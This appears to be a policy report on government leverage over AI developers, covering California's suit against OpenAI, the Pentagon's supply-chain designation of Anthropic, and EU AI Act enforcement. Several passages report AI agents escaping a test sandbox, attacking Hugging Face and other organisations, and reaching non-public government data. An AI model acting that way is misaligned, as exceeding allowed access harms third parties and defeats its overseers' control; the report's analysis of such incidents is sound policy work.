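The size of the penalties depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents against each of two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, about one per cent of what Musk gave OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million Californians who read a misleading statement, they would total $2.5 billion for each defendant. OpenAI therefore cannot easily estimate L, the penalty term in the compliance inequality. An order to change its testing might cost OpenAI more than the fines, since it could slow the development of every new model.

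According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and to a new framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions, and he promised to keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

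Being singled out is a poor defence if OpenAI broke the law, but if a court orders only OpenAI to slow its testing, rivals can take its customers. Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies together. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same unfair competition law as Bonta's first claim. Each company would lose less business under an order against all five, but private groups may find it harder than the state to show that they have the right to sue.

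By about 22 November, there was little news of the case beyond Bonta's weekly newsletter, in which he repeated his claim that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Whether the officials settled for too little

The officials' supporters can point out that they used their leverage to win lasting rights while they had it. The nonprofit still controls the corporation, though OpenAI's first plan would have ended that control. OpenAI cannot cancel the agreement alone, and Bonta must receive advance notice of any attempt to weaken the nonprofit. He gave up very little in exchange, since his promise covered one transaction and he was free to investigate and sue OpenAI a year later. Open Philanthropy and Musk had no comparable rights once OpenAI had spent their money.

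Critics can answer that the officials gave up their leverage when it was greatest, for terms that did not stop hundreds of agents from attacking another company. OpenAI no longer needed the officials' consent once the restructuring was complete, much as a country no longer needs to earn European Union membership after it has joined. In theory, Bonta could still claim that he is released from his promise because OpenAI hid material facts in 2025. But OpenAI has since issued shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars under the new structure, and a judge would be reluctant to undo that.

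Bonta's difficulty in getting information shows how much his position had weakened. In October 2025 OpenAI had a strong reason to answer his questions, because an incomplete answer could have jeopardized the restructuring. In October 2026 he no longer held anything the company needed by a fixed date, and an incomplete answer led to a lawsuit that may take years.

The critics have a stronger case about safety than about control. The officials had already raised safety in their letter of September 2025, so it was within the scope of the negotiations. A duty to report every serious loss of control over an AI system to both states within a few days would have been a small burden on OpenAI at the time, compared with a delay to the restructuring. The officials could also have asked for outside inspections of OpenAI's testing, or extended clause 20 so that the nonprofit paid for experts to investigate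 safety incidents.

It is less clear that such terms would have prevented the attack. A company can report only the incidents it notices, and OpenAI says it learned of this one from Hugging Face. A report of an earlier incident might have helped. According to the complaint, OpenAI's models got into non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the attack. If OpenAI had noticed and been required to report it, officials could have asked about the sandbox before the attack. An inspector might have found the weakness before any incident.

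In 2025 few people outside the AI companies expected a test to end in an attack on another business, and charity lawyers probably didn't either. The officials knew much more about who controls a nonprofit than about how to contain an AI agent, and they gained the most on nonprofit control. This gap in their knowledge may also explain why so many of the safety terms describe powers that OpenAI's committee already had.

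California's prosperity may have made Bonta less demanding in 2025, but it did not stop him from suing. According to a report cited by the Los Angeles Times, the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. By suing one of those two companies anyway, Bonta made his next threat more credible.

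Critics had already asked Bonta to reopen the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public. In May 2026, a coalition including Economic Security California wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of the company's governance, the Economic Security Project reported. The agreement doesn't give Bonta the power to block the sale. But investors dislike buying shares in a company that a court may order to change how it develops its products, so OpenAI may want to settle the lawsuit first. Bonta would then again have something OpenAI could get only from him, and he could ask for the reporting duties and inspections that the 2025 agreement left out.

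## The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic

The two attorneys general had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because they enforce charity law. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was only a customer of Anthropic. It wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow two uses: the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision.

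The US government is far stronger than any AI developer because it can tax, regulate and prosecute. As a customer, though, the Pentagon could only offer or withhold its business, and Anthropic hardly needed the money. The Pentagon's bargaining position was therefore much like that of a foundation offering a modest grant, until the government began to punish Anthropic for refusing on 27 February 2026.

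### A contract worth less than 1 per cent of revenue

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement covered two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), so it was worth at most $100 million a year. That was about 0.7 per cent of Anthropic's February 2026 run rate of about $14 billion, and about 0.15 per cent of its July 2026 run rate of $65 billion.

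Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, citing Anthropic's share prospectus, reports that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue.

Suppose Anthropic was certain to keep the contract if it dropped the two limits and certain to lose it otherwise. The left side of the compliance inequality was then at most $100 million a year, before subtracting the cost of providing the service. If dropping the limits had driven away 1 per cent of Anthropic's other business, the company would have lost about $140 million a year, so even a developer that cared only about money could reasonably have refused.

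These figures leave out future business. The Pentagon was also offering a place on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and a supplier that joined early might have won much larger contracts later. Even so, the Pentagon would have had to promise several times as much money to make the offer hard to turn down.

### The case for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always ruled out the two disputed uses. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance with those limits in place. In autumn 2025 it asked the company to remove every restriction, and Anthropic dropped all but two. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract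 for AI services.

The Pentagon's main argument is that a software company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Congress and the courts set limits on the armed forces, and commanders answer to an elected president, while a company answers to its owners. If the company can rule out a lawful operation, it has a power over national defence that voters did not grant and cannot remove. The objection applies even if the company's rules are sensible, because a supplier with worse judgement could claim the same right.

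Suppliers' restrictions also create a practical problem. If drones attack a base and the defences have to fire within seconds, without a person approving each shot, an officer should not have to work out whether this counts as a fully autonomous weapon under a supplier's terms. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception. If five suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, a system that combined their models would have to obey all five lists.

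Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military that depends on an AI system for a mission cannot plan properly if the supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The problem is worse with AI models because a buyer cannot inspect them as it would hardware. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that government lawyers called the models "staggeringly enormous and opaque".

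According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said in February that the department had no interest in either use Anthropic had ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement. A buyer can reasonably refuse to give a supplier a veto even over things the buyer never plans to do, so the denial does not mean the dispute was unnecessary.

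### The case for the two limits

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail. He believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. A manufacturer that knows its product is unsafe for some purpose has good reason not to sell it for that purpose, even if the law allows it.

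Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Suppose an agency may lawfully read public posts and buy commercial records of people's movements. Human analysts could combine these for a few thousand people, but an AI system might do it for the whole country. If each step is lawful, a promise to follow the law does little to prevent surveillance on that scale.

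Anthropic could also argue that it was not stopping the Pentagon from doing anything, since the Pentagon could buy from other developers and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Officials had used Claude under the same two limits for more than a year without treating those limits as a security risk.

The Pentagon had a good reason not to buy a product on terms it disliked, but that is a much weaker reason to stop others from buying it. Anthropic's argument about weapons is stronger than its argument about surveillance, because it is a technical claim that tests could confirm or overturn as the models improve. The surveillance argument depends more on a political judgement that the law is inadequate, which elected officials have a better claim to make.

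The limits were also hard to enforce. Anthropic could not see what military users typed into Claude and could not switch the model off once the Pentagon had it. It would have learned of a breach only from a leak or a careless remark.

### From lost business to a penalty

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to meet national security needs, to obtain Claude without Anthropic's limits.

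The two threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to the armed forces and the other treats it as essential to them. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would bar military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

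On 3 March Hegseth made two formal designations, one under a 2010 law on sabotage of the military's most sensitive computer systems and the other under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers a wider range of government purchases. The government normally reserves such designations for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

| Government measure | What it stopped | Position in late November 2026 |
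|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Use of Anthropic's products by any federal agency | California court has blocked agencies from enforcing it |
| Hegseth's announcement | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | California court has blocked it |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Anthropic's products in national security systems | California court has struck it down |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Anthropic's products in work on Pentagon contracts | In force, with Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending |

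Michael set out the justification for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March, after the public announcements. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Two days later he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email makes more sense if he saw the designation as a way to get better terms, because it is hard to believe that he feared sabotage by a company he was about to sign with.

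The penalty made refusal much more expensive. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Suppose the company saw a 50 per cent chance of losing $2 billion of business in a year if it refused, and no such risk if it complied. The penalty would then add $1 billion in expected losses to the left side of the inequality, ten times the contract's yearly value.

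Anthropic refused anyway. It may have expected the courts to block most of the penalty. It may also have seen giving in as very damaging. Amodei had told staff and customers for years that safety was the company's purpose, and many of them might have left if he had dropped the limits under threat.

The losses are hard to find in Anthropic's results. Its run rate more than quadrupled between February and July, and its stock market listing on 19 November raised about $81.3 billion, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports. That is about 400 times the Pentagon contract's maximum value. Anthropic might have grown faster without the designation, and its prospectus warns investors that the designation may still cause material losses.

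The government had much more power over Anthropic as a regulator than as a customer. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company switched them off for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions. A threat to cancel a purchase could not have had that effect. The restrictions may have been unrelated to the contract dispute.

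### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each designation rested on a different law. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the government measures challenged there while the case went on. Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to switch to another developer by lawful means (Lin, 2026). She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Fortune, 2026).

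The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing the other case, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. On 8 April, while the United States was fighting Iran, the court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of courts managing military purchases during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026).

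Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by not giving it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the 2010 law applies only to an "adversary" that might sabotage a system, and that Anthropic did not fit that description. Nor, she ruled, did the law let Hegseth make every military contractor stop dealing with Anthropic. The government won on a few points, including a claim about the separation of powers.

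After the ruling, Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. The designation under the 2018 law was indeed still in force.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that this did not require bad intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had allegedly objected to a possible military operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did require malice.

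The California record makes both incidents look less serious. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. The objection was a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to another supplier. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation.

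### Whether the government punished a refusal or a opinion

The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted, which matters to any supplier that might turn down a contract term. Lin saw the designation as retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Michael had written in a memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was engaging in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had accused the company of arrogance. The D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's speech and the designation, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court attributed the designation to the failed negotiations.

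The ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's account of what triggered the penalty. Amodei had published a long essay on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in January and given an interview on the subject on 12 February. Yet on 24 February, Hegseth was still willing to do business with Anthropic if it accepted one contract term. Anthropic could probably have avoided the designation by signing, regardless of what it had said in public.

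But this does not explain why the penalty was so severe. A buyer that only wanted to avoid an unreliable product could have cancelled its own contracts, and nothing in the California record shows that the Pentagon considered a milder measure. No other developer is known to have refused the same term quietly, so nobody can say whether a less outspoken company would have been punished less severely.

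Both courts accept that a government can stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes. Beyond that, it may not punish a company for its opinions, it needs a statute that covers any penalty, and it is supposed to hear from the company before imposing one. The D.C. Circuit weakened the last of these protections. It accepted that the Pentagon had skipped required steps but called the error harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

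If the September ruling stands, an agency can respond to a supplier that rejects a contract term by also keeping it out of other companies' government work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm that will not send its staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk. However, the surviving penalty is much narrower than the one Hegseth announced. It applies to work on Pentagon contracts, and contractors must remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

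Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

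### Who changed course

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's announcements on 27 February, but replacing Claude took longer. The military kept using Claude in the Iran war, and it was September before the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other developers, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

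OpenAI says its contracts also contain limits. In July it listed them as bans on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As written, these go further than Anthropic's two limits, which the Pentagon had rejected.

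The exact wording matters because a ban on surveillance that covers only what the law already forbids would leave the Pentagon with every lawful use, as Hegseth's January order required. Amodei reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer. OpenAI also says companies should help inform such decisions and not make them alone, which is closer to the Pentagon's position on who decides.

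Anthropic made its only known concessions before the threats began, when it dropped most of its restrictions in ordinary negotiations over GenAI.mil. It kept the other two despite the ultimatum, the designation and the months in court. The prospect of more business therefore seems to have won more concessions than the penalty did, although Anthropic probably cared least about the restrictions it gave up early.

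The government also kept working with Anthropic where it had no good substitute. In April the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Within weeks, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Michael later called Mythos "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

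Michael has not softened his position on the original dispute. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, he said on television that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. These restrictions are broader than the two in the court record, so he may have meant the stricter commercial terms that apply to some contractors. He also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or for its supply chain.

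The penalty may have affected other developers more than Anthropic. Technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their own names, filed briefs on Anthropic's side, which suggests they thought they could be next. Anthropic could pay for two lawsuits and wait for the rulings while its sales grew, but a young company that earned half its income from defence contractors would probably have had to accept the Pentagon's terms.

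## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

No law obliged Anthropic to accept the contract term the Pentagon wanted, but the EU does have a law for AI developers. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to help show they are meeting those duties. A developer can refuse to sign the code, but it can avoid the duties only by keeping its models out of a market of about 450 million people.

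### A voluntary code on top of a legal duty

Article 53 of the Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document their models, inform the businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Providers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

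The Act gives little detail on how much testing is enough. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must therefore encourage codes of practice that fill this gap. Independent experts wrote the first code, which has three chapters, with nearly 1,000 participants. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) notes that the experts finished about two months late.

| Chapter | Who it is for | Main commitments |
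|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All providers of general-purpose models | Keep documentation on each model up to date, and share it with the AI Office and businesses that build on the model |
| Copyright | All providers of general-purpose models | Adopt a copyright policy, respect owners who refuse to let their work be copied, and handle complaints |
| Safety and Security | Providers of models with systemic risk | Write a risk framework, assess and reduce risks, decide who is responsible, and report serious incidents |

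Developers could easily meet some of the safety commitments only on paper. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must make named people responsible for risk oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, and give them enough staff, money and computing power. A company can easily assign these roles, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone holding one could delay a release. Incident reporting is more concrete, because a signatory must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. California's agreement with OpenAI had no such deadline.

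In return, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other methods. A company that does not sign has to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance under Article 53(4). Following the code does not guarantee that a company has complied with the Act, as Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* points out, so the law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* overstates the benefit of signing by calling it a presumption of compliance.

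### Who signed and who refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. The Commission's list had 21 full signatories in September 2026, down from 28 in April, but no major developer had left it.

Anthropic said the code advanced principles it had long supported, but some other companies signed without much enthusiasm. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that Google would sign, but warned that the AI Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

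Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. In its announcement on X, it said other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions an overreach. xAI still has to prove that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Its choice suggests that it found the safety chapter easier to accept than the others. A developer can add tests to a model it has already trained, whereas copyright rules may limit what it can train on.

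Meta refused the whole code on 18 July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back frontier models in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on them. Two weeks later the Commission issued an opinion that the code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to the CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The opinion does not fully answer Kaplan's objections, because a code can meet all the Act's requirements and still add others.

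The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had also not signed the code by January 2026, according to an online encyclopaedia's article on the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### Fines and market restrictions from August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. In January 2026 several leading developers were still slow to disclose their training data, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

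On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Draft procedural rules would let its inspectors examine source code and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The draft would also let the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market in urgent cases (Digital Watch, *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*).

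The highest possible fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is more. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for a fine:

- breaking the Act's rules
- ignoring a request for information, or giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer
- failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested
- refusing access to a model for an evaluation

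The Commission can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The company can reply to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount, which gives signatories some further protection.

For a company with $20 billion of turnover, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover, or $600 million. (The fixed sum of €15 million is higher only when turnover is below €500 million.) Suppose the company sees a 12 per cent chance of the full fine if it neglects a duty and a 2 per cent chance if it complies. The fine adds the difference, 0.10 × $600 million, or $60 million, to the left side of the compliance inequality. That is enough to justify a good deal of spending on testing. But if the company's next model will bring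 in $2 billion a year, delaying the release by a month costs about $167 million, so the fine alone would not be enough reason to wait.

A restriction on sales could cost the company more. If it earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, losing that market for six months would cost it $2 billion in sales. If neglecting the duty raised the chance of such a ban by 5 percentage points, the company's expected loss would rise by $100 million. The expected loss from both threats would then be $160 million, almost as much as the month's delay would cost.

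Fast growth makes the fine less of a threat, because the ceiling is based on an earlier year's turnover. If the company's turnover has since tripled to $60 billion, the maximum fine of $600 million is only 1 per cent of its current sales.

The threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to sign. Suppose following the code costs $30 million a year, while a company that refuses could run a less thorough compliance programme of its own for $10 million. Refusing saves $20 million a year, but signing is cheaper if refusal raises the yearly chance of a $600 million fine by more than about 3.3 percentage points. The incentive therefore depends on whether companies expect the Commission to check those that refuse and to reject a less thorough programme.

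### The first requests for information

Within a month, the Commission used its new powers to send requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the requests to 24 August. *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August, which is probably too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August.

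Some of the requests for information were about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor their models after release. Others went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". A company that ignores one still risks a fine under Article 101.

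The requests followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and similar break-ins by Anthropic's models at three organisations. Both companies had told the Commission about these incidents before the public knew, according to CNA's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)).

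On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Commission was still analysing the answers to its August requests, and by late November it had not announced a fine.

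Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of experimental models. But the Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to manage systemic risks that may arise from developing as well as selling them. The code's signatories have promised to manage risk throughout a model's life, which may strengthen the Commission's case against OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the code is only a way of complying with the Act, so a court might decide that it cannot extend what the Act covers.

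The AI Office has few people for this work. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe. In an open letter in November, three civil society groups urged the EU to build the capacity to check what developers say about their computing power and test results. They argued that without this capacity, the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

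### What refusal has cost Meta

UGGC Avocats wrote in 2025 that the Commission had announced stricter checks for companies that did not sign. Neither the Commission nor Meta has said that Meta has faced such checks. The follow-up questions the Commission has disclosed went to two signatories because their AI agents had attacked other organisations.

Meta has kept releasing models. The Act excuses providers from some paperwork if they publish a model's weights under a free and open licence, but this exemption excludes models with systemic risk (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Meta therefore has to prove compliance some other way for its most capable models. This probably means extra legal work, though Meta has not published what it spends.

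In December 2026 the Commission accused Meta of breaking EU law over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* (2026)). The case falls under the Digital Services Act, which is unrelated to the code. That law allows fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover, which for Meta could exceed €11 billion, according to El Universal's *Unión Europea no ve avances suficientes de Meta para proteger a menores*. On the same turnover, the AI Act's 3 per cent ceiling would be over €5.5 billion. So far, refusing the code seems to have done Meta very little harm.

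Companies may also benefit from cooperating without signing the code. Virkkunen said the Commission had not questioned every advanced developer in August because it was already in close dialogue with some of them (Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*). If a company can get gentler treatment by talking to officials, it has less reason to sign.

### Keeping products out of Europe

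A developer that dislikes the Act can withhold its products, and several companies did this under earlier EU laws. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-capable Llama models in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for those models then excluded people and companies based there. Apple held back its iPhone AI features from the EU in 2024, citing EU competition rules, and released them there the following spring. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, two months after most other countries.

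Withholding Llama cost Meta little because it gave the models away. A company that sells subscriptions would lose more revenue. If the company in the earlier example keeps half of its $4 billion of European sales as profit, leaving would cost it $2 billion a year, far more than the $30 million it would spend to follow the code. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no such plans.

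A developer's threat to delay a product is more believable. The developer loses a few months of sales in one region, while European businesses fall behind foreign competitors and complain to their governments. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years.

Regulators can also win such a contest. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it four weeks later after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. These changes cost little compared with losing the Italian market, and OpenAI did not have to retrain its model.

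If a developer withdrew from Europe, Europeans would still face some risks from its models. An agent that escapes from a test in California can attack a server in Paris even if its developer sells nothing in France. The Commission may also have the least leverage over a company's most dangerous models, because the company can use them internally or offer them only to a few American customers. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to its latest model, while talks with Anthropic were still at an early stage, according to MEXC's *Brussels opens separate AI safety talks with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Commission could only request access then, but it can now demand it for models that the Act covers.

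### Pressure from Washington

Most of the largest developers are American, and their government can threaten the EU over matters unrelated to AI, much as Hungary used its veto over aid to Ukraine. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the code while experts were still drafting it. That August President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In December his trade representative threatened to retaliate against European firms and named several possible targets, including Mistral, which had signed the code.

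Some of this pressure seems to have had an effect. In September 2025 the Commission's trade commissioner reportedly held up a fine on Google because of worries about American tariffs on cars, but the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion after a delay of only a few days. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies in the week before the AI Office's powers began in 2026.

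The EU has also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028. American officials wanted weaker rules, but so did many European companies and governments, and the technical standards were late. The rules for general-purpose models affect American developers most directly, yet the Commission began enforcing them on the original date. This suggests American pressure was not the main reason for the postponement.

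The harder decision will be whether to fine an American developer or take its model off the market. If the Commission fined the company in the example $600 million and the United States responded with a 1 per cent tariff on €500 billion of European exports, the tariff would cost €5 billion a year, assuming trade stayed the same. Developers may therefore doubt that the Commission would use its strongest powers. However, a fine is easier to defend after an attack on European systems than after a dispute about documents. According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that the EU had failed to persuade Trump to support global AI rules and hoped for more from Congress after the Democrats won both chambers.

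### When a large market exports its rules

The legal scholar Anu Bradford offers a more optimistic view of the EU's power in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She argues that companies often follow EU rules worldwide even when no other government asks them to. This happens when five conditions hold:

1. The market is too valuable to leave.
2. The regulator has the expertise and authority to enforce its rules.
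3. Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
4. Companies cannot escape the rules by moving, as with rules that protect consumers in the market.
5. It costs more to run separate versions for different markets than to follow the strictest rule everywhere.

AI developers meet the first and fourth conditions fairly well, since they cannot move Europe's customers to another country. The second is doubtful while the AI Office has so few safety staff. Whether they meet the fifth depends on the rule. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer will rarely train a second one for Europe, so a rule about training data or dangerous abilities can affect customers worldwide. But a company can write a report for the AI Office without changing anything elsewhere, and Meta's Llama licence shows that a company can also exclude one region with a few lines of text.

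Suppose a developer can apply a safety measure to its one global model for $40 million or make a separate European version for $90 million. The developer will apply the measure everywhere, as Bradford predicts. But if the measure also delays the worldwide release by a month, at a cost of $167 million, the developer would do better to release the model elsewhere first and in Europe a month later. Her argument therefore works best for rules that add cost without delay.

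### Whether the code changed safety frameworks

The code requires signatories with the most advanced models to have a safety framework, but most of the leading developers already had one. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google followed in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. Meta, which later refused to sign the code, published its own in February 2025. The leading developers would therefore almost certainly have had frameworks without the code.

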